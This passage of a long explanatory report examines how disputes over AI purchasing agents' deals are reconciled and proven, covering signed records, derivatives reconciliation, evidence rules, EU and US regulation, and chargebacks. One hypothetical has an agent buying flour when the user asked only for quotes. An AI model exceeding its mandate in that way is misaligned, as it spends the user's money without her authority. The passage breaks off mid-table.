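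If three independent records are each wrong one time in ten, all three will be wrong together one time in a thousand, but if two of them are copies of the third, all three will be wrong one time in ten. An investigator should therefore ask what each record-holder observed for itself. The payment service observed that €352 left the bakery's account, which is excellent evidence of the charge but no evidence of the price the parties agreed.

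Computer scientists have studied a related problem called Byzantine agreement, in which several computers have to settle on one value even though some of them may send false messages or send conflicting messages to different computers. Haeberlen and colleagues note that the usual protocols work as long as fewer than one-third of the participants are faulty.

Four participants are enough to tolerate one faulty one. They act when three agree, because the faulty one may never answer. Any two groups of three share at least two members, and at most one of those is faulty. The groups could therefore reach different results only if an honest participant supported two different values, which it wouldn't do. The five record-holders in the flour deal could also tolerate only one faulty member, since two is more than a third of five, so an alliance between the mill and the marketplace would exceed that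 limit.

Byzantine agreement ensures that the honest participants end up with the same value, and that if they all started with the same value, they keep it. It doesn't ensure that the value is true. If everyone copied €0.88 from a faulty catalogue, they would agree on €0.88. The method is useful for keeping several copies of an order book identical, but not for finding out what the mill offered on Monday.

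### Reconciling the flour deal

The bakery's agent notices the problem on Monday evening, when the payment doesn't match its log. The parties should first preserve their records by exporting their messages and log entries, asking their platforms to suspend deletion, and leaving their own mistakes uncorrected for now. The bakery and the mill should then exchange hashes of their exports before showing any contents. Otherwise, whoever discloses second could adjust its records to fit the other's.

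Next, they check the signatures using public keys they had before the dispute, not keys supplied with the files, and check whether anyone had revoked a key. Suppose this leaves the following documents. Each hash comes from applying the toy function to the sum of the figures in the offer.

| Time | Document | Signed by | Figures | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Offer, version 1 | Mill | 1, 400 kg, 80 cents | 49 |
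| 10:04 | Acceptance | Bakery's agent | Accepts offer 49 | |
| 10:20 | Offer, version 2 | Mill | 2, 400 kg, 88 cents | 19 |
| 10:21 | Charge | Payment service | €352 | |

The third step is to find the last terms that both sides signed. The acceptance contains the hash 49, so the bakery accepted €0.80. The mill signed a later offer at €0.88, but nobody accepted it, so that price never became part of the deal. The mill's log showing €0.88 isn't forged. Most likely, the mill's software updated the order after the acceptance and the marketplace charged the new price.

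The hash in the acceptance is essential here. If the bakery's agent had replied only "agreed", the mill could argue that the message answered version 2 and that one of the clocks was wrong. If the search turned up a second acceptance, for offer 19, the charge would be correct and the bakery's log would be out of date.

Sometimes there are no jointly signed terms, for example because the acceptance is missing. The parties then need a priority rule that they agreed before the deal, such as:

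1. the latest terms that both sides signed,
2. failing that, an offer signed by one side for which the other signed a receipt, if the buyer then took delivery without objecting,
3. failing that, the marketplace's order page as it stood at the time of payment.

They should also agree that an automatic payment doesn't count as acceptance of a new price. Otherwise, the €352 charge would itself be evidence of acceptance. The ranking is partly arbitrary and can favour the wrong side in a particular case. Its advantage is that the parties choose it before they know whom it will help.

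The parties need a shared framework for agreeing which record takes priority. Reid and colleagues distinguish "federated" settings, where several organisations' agents work under shared rules, from open environments with no central authority. A marketplace can set a priority rule for everyone in its terms. Two agents that meet on the open internet probably have no such rule, so they should agree on one before they discuss a price.

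Finally, the parties correct the error with a new entry:

| Entry | Content | Running total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Charge of €352 | €352 |
| Correction | Refund of €32; corrects the charge above; price per offer 49 | €320 |

Both sides sign the correction and keep the original entry. The payment service did take €352, and the bakery's bank statement will still show it, so deleting the charge would create a new mismatch. It would also break any hash chain that contains the entry. If the refund never arrives, keeping both entries also lets the bakery show that the mill agreed to it.

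If the mill rejects this result, only €32 remains in dispute. The delivery can go ahead while an arbitrator considers the preserved records.

### Would a shared record avoid the problem?

The bakery and the mill had to reconcile their logs because they kept separate ones. Eberhardt and Habiba examined whether agents from different businesses would do better with a shared record of their conversation. They built Talea, which stores agents' messages as signed records on the AT Protocol, the system that the social network Bluesky uses. Every reply contains a fingerprint of the exact message it answers, as the bakery's acceptance did.

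They identified six requirements for coordination between businesses and found that the protocol supports five, including verifiable identity and links to exact content, but not confidentiality for individual records. That matters a great deal in their invented example, in which an airline needs 300 hotel rooms after a disruption and has a budget of 200,000 dirhams. Hotel A offers 120 rooms, hotel B 100 and hotel C 80.

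The airline can't let the hotels see each other's prices, its total budget or how many rooms it still needs. So each hotel sees only a private thread with the airline, as it would with an ordinary two-party log. Only the airline can see all three deals. Eberhardt and Habiba conclude that any system would give this result, because it follows from commercial confidentiality, not the technology. If hotel A and the airline disagree about a price, the shared record doesn't add a third party who saw what they agreed.

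Confidentiality is also hard to maintain during bargaining. The airline asks hotel A to go down to 560 dirhams because hotel B has offered 580. The counter-offer reveals something about B's price, even if the software blocks every message that mentions that price.

The study's treatment of silence is its most useful part for ordinary deals. When the airline accepts A's final offer of 120 rooms at 600 dirhams, its software reserves 72,000 dirhams. If the deadline passes without an answer, the airline must not release the money, because the hotel may have sent a confirmation in time that hasn't arrived yet. The airline can release the money only if it receives a signed refusal from the hotel. If it receives records of both a confirmation and a refusal for the same offer, its software leaves the accounts unchanged and sets the conflicting record aside for investigation.

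Eberhardt and Habiba checked a simplified model of these rules in three configurations, with 448, 448 and 576 possible states, and found no violations. When they changed the model to release money at the deadline, a confirmed booking could lose its funding. Under the safe rule, however, a hotel that never answers can tie up the money indefinitely. For a €320 order, the bakery would probably rather take the small risk of paying for two deliveries than have no flour.

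Eberhardt and Habiba haven't shown that shared records work better than separate ones, and don't claim to have. They have run only the messaging part of Talea, in a test environment under a single operator. The controls on money and confidentiality exist only as a design. They expect any benefit to be inside one organisation, for example when an auditor joins later and has to reconstruct why the airline paid different prices. They propose testing this by comparing Talea with separate logs that have the same controls.

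Their case also doesn't cover the flour deal, where the parties cooperate and don't mind sharing the terms of one order. A common thread might help there. But owners can change or delete their records on the AT Protocol, which doesn't guarantee that old versions survive or that messages from different parties appear in an agreed order. So the bakery and the mill would still have to keep their own copies and compare them.

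### How derivatives traders compare their books

Financial firms have long had to deal with records that disagree. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat or an interest rate. Firms trade many of them directly with each other, so each firm has its own record of the deal. Some contracts run for decades, and an unnoticed difference between the records can become very expensive.

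*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 149/2013* sets out three safeguards for derivatives that don't pass through a central clearing house. The two sides must confirm the terms as soon as possible after the trade, regularly compare their whole portfolios to find misunderstandings, and have a dispute procedure in place before they trade.

Under the UK version of Article 13, in the FCA's *Portfolio reconciliation*, firms must also agree in writing how they will reconcile their records before they enter into a contract. They can reconcile the records themselves or appoint a qualified third party. The comparison covers the key terms of each trade and the value each side puts on it. ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, advises firms to decide whether to hire an outside vendor based on the size of the portfolio, the service they need and how often they reconcile.

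Financial firms with at least 500 contracts between them must reconcile their records every business day, those with 51 to 499 every week, and those with fewer every quarter. The rules also require a specific process for disputes that last more than five business days. Financial firms must report a dispute to their regulator if it involves more than €15 million and has lasted at least 15 business days.

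A second comparison takes place outside the firms, at trade repositories, which are companies that collect derivatives data for regulators. Both sides report their trades to them, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1858* (2022) requires the repositories to try to match the two reports. A table in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022) specifies how closely each field has to match and from what date. For example, the product's identifying code must be identical from the start of reporting, while the identifier of an earlier, related trade has to match only from two years later. The identifier for a package of trades doesn't have to match at all. Perrott (2026), in *When Do Validations Kick In For Certain EMIR Refit Fields?*, gives April 2026 as the start of this second phase in the EU and September 2026 in the UK.

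Phasing in the fields to be compared is sensible, because a system that flags every trivial difference on its first day will make the important ones hard to find. The bakery and the mill could require an exact match on price and delivery date but allow a 1% difference in delivered weight.

None of this determines which side is right. When the records don't match, the firms have to talk, and they use their dispute procedure if that fails. The European Commission mentions arbitration and market polling, in which outsiders supply a price. Polling works well when two banks disagree about what a contract is worth today. It would be less useful for the flour, because the price other mills charged on Monday doesn't show what this mill agreed to.

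Agents could adopt most of this with very little effort. Each evening, the bakery's and the mill's agents could exchange signed lists of open orders with quantities, prices and delivery dates, and report any difference to a person. A quarterly comparison would be too slow, since an AI provider may delete its records after 30 days. If the agents compared lists daily, the bakery would learn of the €0.88 on Monday evening, before the mill had loaded the flour.

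## Does the law treat any one record as authoritative?

The law has no default rule for which record of an ordinary purchase takes priority. If the parties haven't agreed on one, a court weighs whatever records it receives. The law does require an authoritative copy for a few kinds of document, mostly ones that people buy and sell.

### Documents that only one person can hold

Suppose the mill keeps 50 tonnes of wheat in a warehouse and has a receipt for it. The warehouse must release the wheat to whoever holds the receipt, so the mill can sell the wheat without moving it, by handing the receipt to a buyer. The mill can hand a paper receipt to only one buyer, but it could email identical copies of an electronic receipt to ten.

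Lawmakers solved this problem with "control", which does for an electronic document what possession does for paper. Under the UK's Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023, an electronic warehouse receipt, bill of lading or promissory note has the same effect as the paper version if a reliable system

- distinguishes the document from any copies,
- protects it against unauthorised changes,
- prevents more than one person from controlling it at a time,
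- lets that person demonstrate control,
- takes control away from the old holder when the document changes hands.

People who act jointly count as one person. Exercising control means using, transferring or disposing of the document, not just reading it. A thousand people could therefore view the wheat receipt, as long as only one could transfer it.

In 2017 UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, published a template for such laws, the Model Law on Electronic Transferable Records. Bahrain, Singapore and France have based legislation on it. The model law requires a reliable method that identifies the electronic record as the transferable one, keeps it under someone's exclusive control for as long as it has legal effect, and preserves its content. A method counts as reliable if it is proven to have worked in the case at hand, so a party can't escape its obligations by showing that the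 system might have failed.

In the US, the rules are in the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the states enact. They first covered chattel paper, a record of a debt secured on particular goods or of a lease of goods. If the bakery buys an oven on credit, the dealer can sell the signed contract to a bank, which then collects the instalments. From 2001 a bank could control an electronic contract of this kind through a "single authoritative copy" that was unique, identifiable and unalterable except for certain permitted changes.

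Amendments from 2022, which most states have adopted, also allow several authoritative copies. A blockchain stores the same data on thousands of computers, so picking one copy as the real one would be pointless. Under the amendments, the bank must be able to tell authoritative copies from the rest and identify itself as the owner on each, and it alone must have the power to transfer them.

The amendments also created a broader category, the "controllable electronic record", which can include bitcoin. A person controls such a record if she can enjoy substantially all its benefit, stop others from doing so, transfer it, and identify herself as the one with these powers, for instance with a cryptographic key. Someone who buys the record in good faith, and obtains control without notice of another person's claim, takes it free of that claim. If the bakery's agent traded such assets and the software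 firm held the bakery's key, the firm could sell the record to an innocent buyer, and the bakery could then pursue only the firm.

Control determines who may collect or transfer something, but doesn't show that the document is accurate. The holder of a receipt for 50 tonnes may still find only 45 in the warehouse.

### Why the flour order has no such copy

The bakery's right to 400 kg of flour comes from its agreement with the mill, not from holding a document. The mill owes the flour to the bakery however many copies of the order exist, and nobody else can collect it by getting a copy. A contract of this size may not need a record at all, because US sales law generally requires written evidence only for goods costing $500 or more.

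The US Federal Rules of Evidence allow several originals of one contract. Rule 1001 defines an original to include any counterpart that the signer intended to have the same effect and any printout that accurately reflects stored data. The bakery and the mill can therefore each bring an original to court, and if the two differ, the judge can't choose between them by asking which is the original.

### How US courts admit electronic records

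Two programs can make a binding contract under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, even if no person saw the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Under the uniform act, a party can prove attribution in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure worked. The mill's digital signature would be strong evidence that the offer came from the mill, but the mill could still try to prove that someone had stolen the key.

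Suppose the bakery and the mill agree to compare hashes of every order. The bakery sends its hash, but the mill skips the comparison, and a transmission error turns 400 kg into 4,000 kg. Under the uniform act, the bakery can avoid the effect of the faulty order if the comparison would have revealed the error. The rule covers only transmission errors, and only where the parties agreed on a checking procedure, but it gives businesses a reason to agree on one.

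A record must also be admissible. In federal court, the party presenting it must first authenticate it, which requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate a computer system's output by describing the system and showing that it produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a study of federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026, discusses the criticism that this wording confuses authenticity with reliability. It also relays a warning that deleting the provision could cause trouble for simple machine-generated evidence, which would include most payment logs.

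The next obstacle is the rule against hearsay, which bars using statements made outside court to prove that they are true. It rarely blocks the mill's offer, because the bakery would be using the mill's own words against it. The bakery will find it harder to use its own accounts. They can be admitted as business records if someone with knowledge made them at or near the time of the events, as a regular practice of the business, unless the mill shows that they are untrustworthy.

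A court may consider when and why a record was made. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway wanted to use a statement its engineer gave after a crossing accident. The US Supreme Court upheld the statement's exclusion because the railway's business was running trains, not preparing for lawsuits. The software firm could expect the same objection if it wrote its account of Monday's forecast only after the bakery had complained.

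Entries that a machine generates without human input usually avoid the hearsay rule. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the parties disputed which side of the Mexican border an arrest had taken place on. A federal appeals court held that a marker Google Earth had placed automatically from coordinates was not hearsay, because no person had made the statement. That reasoning works well for a ledger entry of €320, but less well for an agent's message that delivery is confirmed, since a language model can produce such a message without checking anything.

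Since 2017, parties have been able to authenticate many electronic records without a live witness. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify that a system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) allows the same kind of certificate for copied data, which experts normally verify by comparing hashes. The other side must receive notice and can object. Furman (2026) points out in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that a certificate establishes only authenticity, so the opponent can still argue that the information is unreliable.

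All five record-holders in the flour deal could probably get their records admitted. The judge or jury would then have to decide between €0.80 and €0.88, and no rule gives the marketplace's page more weight than the bakery's log. England's presumption that computers work correctly, which did great harm in the Horizon cases, doesn't help when records from two computers conflict.

### Proposed Rule 707

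US evidence law handles an AI's logs better than its conclusions. Rule 702 requires expert witnesses to show that their methods are reliable, including any AI they use. But a party might present an AI's conclusion through someone who only ran the program. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT had concluded the defendant was guilty. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no rule directly prevents this.

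Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the standards for expert testimony to such evidence. The law firm Proskauer reports that the advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and that public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026. Judge Furman, who chairs the committee, describes the response as mixed. Most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Some thought the problem hadn't yet arisen, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others replied that it was already happening in criminal cases. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to Lexvisio (2026).

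The committee revised the draft in May 2026 so that it covers only evidence "produced by artificial intelligence". A party without an expert witness would have to show that the output

- will help the judge or jury,
- rests on sufficient facts or data,
- comes from reliable principles and methods,
- applies them reliably to the case.

Showing this would ordinarily require an expert, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The other side would also need reasonable notice.

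The revised rule would probably not cover the payment service's ledger, because reading a charge of €352 from a database takes no expertise. It probably wouldn't cover Monday's forecast either, if the bakery wanted to prove only that the agent had given a figure of 400 kg. But if the software firm used an AI to analyse a year of logs and explain why the forecast was wrong, the firm would have to show that the analysis was reliable, because a human who gave that explanation in court would be an expert.

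In its note on the draft, the committee suggests that courts applying that test look at what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. An operator with a complete, anchored log would be in a much better position than one with only the final answer. The incentive to keep such a log is modest, though, because the draft applies only to evidence that would otherwise need an expert.

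Rule 707 is not in force, and it may never be. In May the committee decided not to publish the revised draft for comment and to consult technical experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated then that any version was more than three years from taking effect. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, by the advocacy group LCJ, describes the October symposium as a chance to reconsider whether a rule is needed at all. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* was describing officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

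The same committee's draft rule on AI forgeries, 901(c), is more relevant to the flour deal. If the mill claimed that the bakery had used AI to fabricate the €0.80 offer, it would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to conclude that the bakery had. The bakery would then have to prove that the offer was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. A valid signature from the mill's key would be strong evidence of this, but a screenshot might not be. The committee thinks the rule is unnecessary for now. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 respondents had dealt with the issue.

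### What EU law presumes

European law gives certain records an advantage. The EU's eIDAS regulation on electronic identification and trust services, adopted in 2014 and extended to ledgers in 2024, attaches legal presumptions to services that meet its "qualified" standard. Four of these services would be useful to businesses whose agents trade with each other.

| Qualified service | What a court must presume | What it leaves open in the flour deal |
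|---|---|---|
| Electronic timestamp | The date and time are accurate, and the data have not changed since | Whether the mill made the offer |
| Electronic ledger | The entries are in a unique and accurate chronological order and have not changed | Whether the entries are true, and whether any are missing |
| Electronic seal, a company's counterpart to a personal signature | The data came from the company named and have not changed | Whether the mill's agent had authority to sell at €0.80 |
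| Registered delivery | The identified sender sent the data, the identified addressee received them, and the stated times are accurate | Whether the recipient agreed to the terms |

Registered delivery deserves more attention than it gets in proposals for agents. It provides evidence that the bakery's acceptance arrived, even if the mill never sends a receipt, but both businesses would have to use the service.

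Before a company can offer a qualified service, it must pass an assessment by an accredited body, obtain approval from a national supervisor, and appear on that country's public "trusted list". It then has to pay for a new audit at least every two years. A qualified timestamp from any member state is recognized in all of them. If a qualified provider causes damage by breaking its duties under the regulation, the court presumes that it acted deliberately or negligently, whereas a customer of an unqualified provider has to prove this.

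The provider of a qualified timestamp must use an accurate time source linked to Coordinated Universal Time and sign or seal the result. One or more qualified providers must create and manage a qualified ledger. This rules out Bitcoin, which is hard to alter but has no provider to supervise, and an ordinary hash chain on the software firm's computers. The firm could still have a qualified provider timestamp the latest hash of its chain. The presumption would then cover the hash and its date, but not the completeness of the log.

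These presumptions shift the burden of proof, and the other side can rebut them. Suppose the bakery has a copy of the mill's offer with a qualified timestamp of 10:00 on Monday. If the mill says the offer didn't exist until Wednesday, it has to prove that. It might show that the provider's clock was wrong, that a thief was using the provider's signing key, or that the provider had lost its qualified status before Monday. The regulation doesn't specify how strong this evidence must be, so that depends on national rules of procedure.

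Often the better response is to accept the presumption and argue about something else, such as whether a timestamped withdrawal ever reached the bakery.

### What an ordinary log or blockchain gets

Under eIDAS, a court may not refuse to admit an electronic timestamp or ledger as evidence merely because it is electronic or unqualified. But a party relying on an unqualified record has to persuade the court that it works, which may mean hiring an expert. In *AZ Factory v Valeria Moda* (2025), a court in Marseille accepted blockchain timestamps as evidence in a fashion house's copyright claim, although they carried no presumption under eIDAS.

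The difference in proof probably matters most in small disputes. A bank with €50 million at stake can afford an expert to explain Merkle trees to a judge, but nobody will hire one over €320 of flour. With a qualified timestamp, the bakery may not need that explanation. However, the parties with the most to gain from a presumption are also the least likely to have heard of it.

Vermont has had a legal presumption specifically for blockchain records since 2016. A record is self-authenticating if a qualified person swears to how and when it was entered, and the court presumes that the recorded time is right and that the person shown as making the entry did so. The presumption expressly doesn't cover whether the contents are true or legally valid. China's 2021 rules for online litigation similarly let courts find that data have not changed since being put on a blockchain, unless there is sufficient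 evidence to the contrary.

In all these systems, the presumption covers a record's date, order, origin or integrity, but not whether its contents are true. If the bakery and the mill have entered different prices on two qualified ledgers, the court must presume that neither entry has changed, but it still has to decide which price they agreed on.

### Logging under the EU's AI Act

A legal duty to keep records can at least ensure that there is something to weigh. The EU's AI Act imposes such a duty for "high-risk" AI systems, in three articles:

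| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or puts its name on it | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the automatic logs that are under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system | Keep the automatic logs that are under its control, for the same minimum period |

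Other EU or national laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month period. Banks must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. Six months is much longer than the 30 days that an AI provider may store responses by default, but it is short for a contract dispute. German law, for example, usually gives a party three years to sue.

None of these duties applies yet. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. These dates apply to deployers as well as providers (Data Protection Report, 2026).

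Buying flour is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the bakery's purchasing agent wouldn't have to keep logs. AI software that screened the bakery's job applicants generally would. Businesses mostly can't rely on the Act to preserve evidence of their agents' deals.

Even for high-risk systems, the logs are meant for safety. Article 12 requires them to capture events that help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor it in use. It doesn't require a hash chain, an outside witness or a copy for the counterparty. Authorities can demand access, but these articles don't give a counterparty that right. If the logs are on a third company's servers, the provider and the deployer could each use the phrase "under its control" to argue that the duty falls on someone else.

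The AI Act also doesn't give the logs it requires priority over other records. If a lender's log and a borrower's screenshot conflict about a credit decision, a court has to weigh them under its ordinary rules. A lender that kept its log for six months has complied with the Act even if the log is wrong.

### The AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act, S. 5051 in the US Senate, is the bill closest to a record-keeping law for commercial agents. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as pending in the Commerce Committee.

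The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would require AI agents to keep real-time records of what they do for a user and to hand them over on request. Terms of service could not waive this duty. The bill would also give people the right to send an agent to a large online platform on the same terms as if they went themselves. In return, the agent would owe its user duties that Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) calls "fiduciary-like", comparable to those of a trustee. The Federal Trade Commission would register the companies that offer such agents and could remove those that break the rules.

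A user therefore wouldn't need a court order to see the operator's log of what her agent had done. But the draft covers only agents that deal with platforms that have more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, so a marketplace for bakery supplies would be far too small.

The duty to keep records also has an exception for any that the user has told the agent to delete. That makes sense for privacy, but it can remove evidence needed in a dispute. Suppose a shopper has told her agent to delete its records every evening. She then tells it to accept a non-refundable price and later regrets the purchase. The agent could comply with the draft and have no record to show the seller. The draft's record-keeping clause also sets no retention period, gives the seller no right to a copy, and does not require hashes or signatures.

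Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address when an agent legally binds its user, or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authority. The bill also has no rule for choosing between the agent's record and the platform's. A court might well find a real-time log persuasive because it was made before anyone had a reason to lie, but that is only an argument about how much weight the log deserves, and the platform could make the same argument about its own log.

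### NIST's questions about agent logs

NIST began work on agents' identity in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to make agents log their actions and intent in a "tamper-proof and verifiable" way, and how to ensure non-repudiation while linking each action to a human's authorisation.

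A tamper-evident log is not enough to make a record "tamper-proof", and recording intent is even harder. The agent can write down why it bought the flour, but that explanation is also text generated by the model and may not be the real reason. Linking the purchase to a mandate the user signed herself is more achievable.

The standards that Booth and colleagues propose to examine mainly cover identity and access. They include OAuth, which lets a user give a program limited access to an account, and the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools. The list contains no transparency log or common format for audit trails, although Booth and colleagues invite suggestions. The project would start inside single enterprises, so it wouldn't at first cover deals between firms like the bakery and the mill.

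The comment period closed on 2 April. NIST plans to turn the project into a voluntary practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products. The June draft of S. 5051 would give NIST 180 days from enactment to identify open protocols for auditable records of agents' actions, or to write model standards if none existed.

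## Who decides a dispute over an agent's deal, and on what evidence?

A court could choose between €0.80 and €0.88, but €32 is too small a sum to sue over. If the bakery paid by card and the mill refuses to refund the difference, the bakery can ask its bank for a chargeback, which reverses all or part of a card payment. The bank then has to settle the dispute over the agents' deal, mostly from documents the mill uploads.

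### A chargeback over €32

Shopify's *Responding to chargebacks and inquiries* sets out the procedure for businesses that sell through its online shops. In the flour deal it would go like this:

1. The bakery tells its bank that it agreed to pay €320 and that the mill charged €352.
2. The bank opens a chargeback. The mill loses the disputed €32 at once and also pays a fee, often around €15.
3. The mill has a limited time to submit evidence, usually 7 to 21 days.
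4. The bakery's bank and the card company decide. Shopify has no say in the result.

The bakery would have to prove its claim in a lawsuit before it got any money, but in a chargeback it gets the money by making a plausible complaint, and the mill has to produce evidence to get it back. With a fee of €15 and an hour of paperwork, the mill will probably give up €32 even if it is right.

The bank may give the merchant a document explaining the customer's complaint. Shopify passes on the bank's reasons for ruling against a merchant only in some escalated cases, so a merchant can lose without learning why.

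A chargeback doesn't settle what the contract requires, so the mill could lose one and still sue the bakery for the €32. But the mill can't use its terms of sale to avoid chargebacks, because Visa forbids merchants to make customers waive them.

### Where the agent's instructions come in

Card networks sort disputes by reason code, and the code determines what evidence counts. Chargeflow, a company that fights chargebacks for merchants, says in its guide *User Consent in Agentic Payments* that agents' purchases fall under the same codes as other purchases. Visa's main codes cover fraud, cancelled subscriptions and goods that don't match their description. A wrong amount, as in the flour deal, has its own code.

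These codes don't fit some agents' mistakes well. Suppose the baker asked only for quotes and her agent bought the flour anyway, as in the case of the unwanted shirt. The flour matches its description, and she hasn't cancelled anything. She could claim fraud, but she gave the agent her card details herself. The AI company holds the record of her instruction but isn't a party to the chargeback, so her bank sees that record only if she or the mill obtains it.

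Chargeflow argues that a customer who sets up an agent hasn't approved everything it buys. For each disputed order, it wants the merchant to prove consent with evidence of the authority the customer delegated, the basket she approved and the agent's identity. PayPal's seller protection scheme checks only whether the customer authorised the payment and whether the item arrived, and doesn't assess the AI's intent or behaviour. The order for flour the baker didn't want could easily pass both checks.

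Visa also lets a merchant answer a fraud claim by showing earlier payments on the same card that the customer didn't report as fraud and that match the new order in details such as the device or delivery address. Since 24 October 2026, according to Chargeflow, these payments can come from more than one merchant, which helps a shop that an agent is using for the first time. But if the software firm's servers placed all the orders, a matching device shows only that the same firm was involved each time, not that the baker wanted this order.

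Shopify now gives merchants more evidence for disputes over agents' orders, according to a 25 November announcement reported in PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026). This evidence can cover only orders that Shopify recognises as an agent's. An agent can also use a shop's ordinary website, where, Chargeflow warns, the merchant controls no record except its own logs. Chargeflow adds that there are no public data yet on disputes over agents' orders, so nobody can say how often merchants win them.

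### Who should bear the loss?

Retailers and AI providers each try to leave the loss with someone else. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reports that retailers such as Target treat an agent's choices as the customer's own. OpenAI's 2025 terms for individual users capped its liability at $100 or what the user had paid it in the past year, whichever was greater. The checkout protocol OpenAI launched that September kept the retailer as the official seller, so the retailer faces any chargeback. Customers have some reason for caution, and PYMNTS reports that only 23% of US consumers trust AI to handle payments.

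Banks have to judge these disputes, and in September 2026 six of them asked for better evidence. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that they want each purchase to carry an auditable record of what the customer asked the agent to do, what authority she gave it, and what happened before and after payment. Pizzolato's *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (2026) lists Bank of America and Capital One among the six and notes that financial technology and payment companies are already pressing ahead.

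The request for the customer's instruction is the most valuable part, because a signed mandate may not show what she originally asked for. If the record shows she asked for "quotes only", the agent made the mistake, and neither the baker nor the mill could easily have prevented it. Even with this evidence, a chargeback can only move money between those two, so the bank would have to choose which of them pays for an error by the AI company's product. The loser would have to pursue the AI company separately.

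### What agents can prove about an offer today

A bank can weigh only what somebody kept. To find out what evidence merchants' websites provide, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, held the shopping task fixed and varied the merchant. The study has three parts:

| Part | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Full assessment, 29 September | Four large merchants: an airline, a resort, a hotel and a subscription service | The published terms confirmed none of the four planned purchases |
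| Access test, 30 September | 555 sites of merchants that two payment processors name as clients | Neither of two agents that identified themselves could read the home page at 105 sites (18.9%) |
| Automatic assessment, 3 and 7 October | 330 merchants with online shops, nearly all retailers | The pages settled the full price, including tax and shipping, at 18 merchants |

In the full assessments, the researchers checked each planned purchase against seven criteria, including the total price, the refund terms and the seller's identity. They rated a criterion "determinate" if the merchant's pages showed whether it was met, "indeterminate" if they read the pages and still couldn't tell, and "unknown" if they couldn't read them. The resort included a compulsory charge in its nightly rate but didn't mention tax on the page, so an agent with a fixed budget couldn't tell whether the room was affordable.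 The cancellation rule was clear and didn't meet the buyer's conditions, so the agent could reject the room without knowing the total. The airline promised cancellation without penalty within 24 hours on one page, but said on another that part of the fare wasn't refundable.

The researchers also gave each merchant a readiness score, with a safeguard against scoring only the pages an agent happened to see. If C is the share of the tests (by weight) that they could decide and L is the share the merchant passed, then

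score = 100 × L / C,

lowest possible score = 100 × L,

highest possible score = 100 × (L + 1 − C).

The last two assume the merchant would fail or pass every undecided test. For agents that identified themselves, the hotel scored 50 on 15% of the tests, so its true score could be anywhere from 7.5 to 92.5. The subscription service also scored 50, but on 90% of the tests, so its true score could only be between 45 and 55.

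The most important finding for disputes is that, at all four merchants, the agent's own record of what it had seen was the only evidence before purchase of the terms that were clear. None of the merchants signed its offer at that stage. An agent using AP2 would get a signed checkout, but only from a merchant that had adopted the protocol. The researchers stopped before checkout, so they didn't see any confirmation that a completed order might have produced.

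The figure of 18 passing merchants out of 330 is weaker evidence. With the simpler of the two test agents, the total failed the test at 178 merchants, 137 because of tax and 41 because of shipping, and the software couldn't decide the other 134. A repeat on 8 October changed only 1.5% of the checks on page content, so the method is consistent, but not necessarily accurate. When an AI model reviewed 192 of the software's verdicts on prices and other important terms, it agreed with only 62%. Most of the errors made merchants look worse than they were.

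Under the rules, a total also counted as open if the merchant said on the page that tax applied but gave no rate, even though an agent might know the rate. EU law generally requires shops to show consumers prices that include tax, so the gap may be much smaller in the EU than in the US and Canada, where these merchants sell.

One AI assistant gave all the verdicts in the four full assessments, and it had also helped write the rules. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues say a second reader could reasonably disagree about the airline's refund. The study therefore shows that agents do encounter offers they can't later prove, but not how often this happens or how many disputes it causes.

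### RAILS: no settlement on weak evidence

The researchers graded the merchants' evidence on a scale from an earlier paper by two members of the team. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) proposes a "clearing" system that determines whether an agent met its obligation and sends a payment service instructions for handling the money. Suppose the mill has promised 400 kg as 16 sacks of 25 kg, and the bakery counts only 14.

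| Grade | Kind of evidence | In the flour deal |
|---|---|---|
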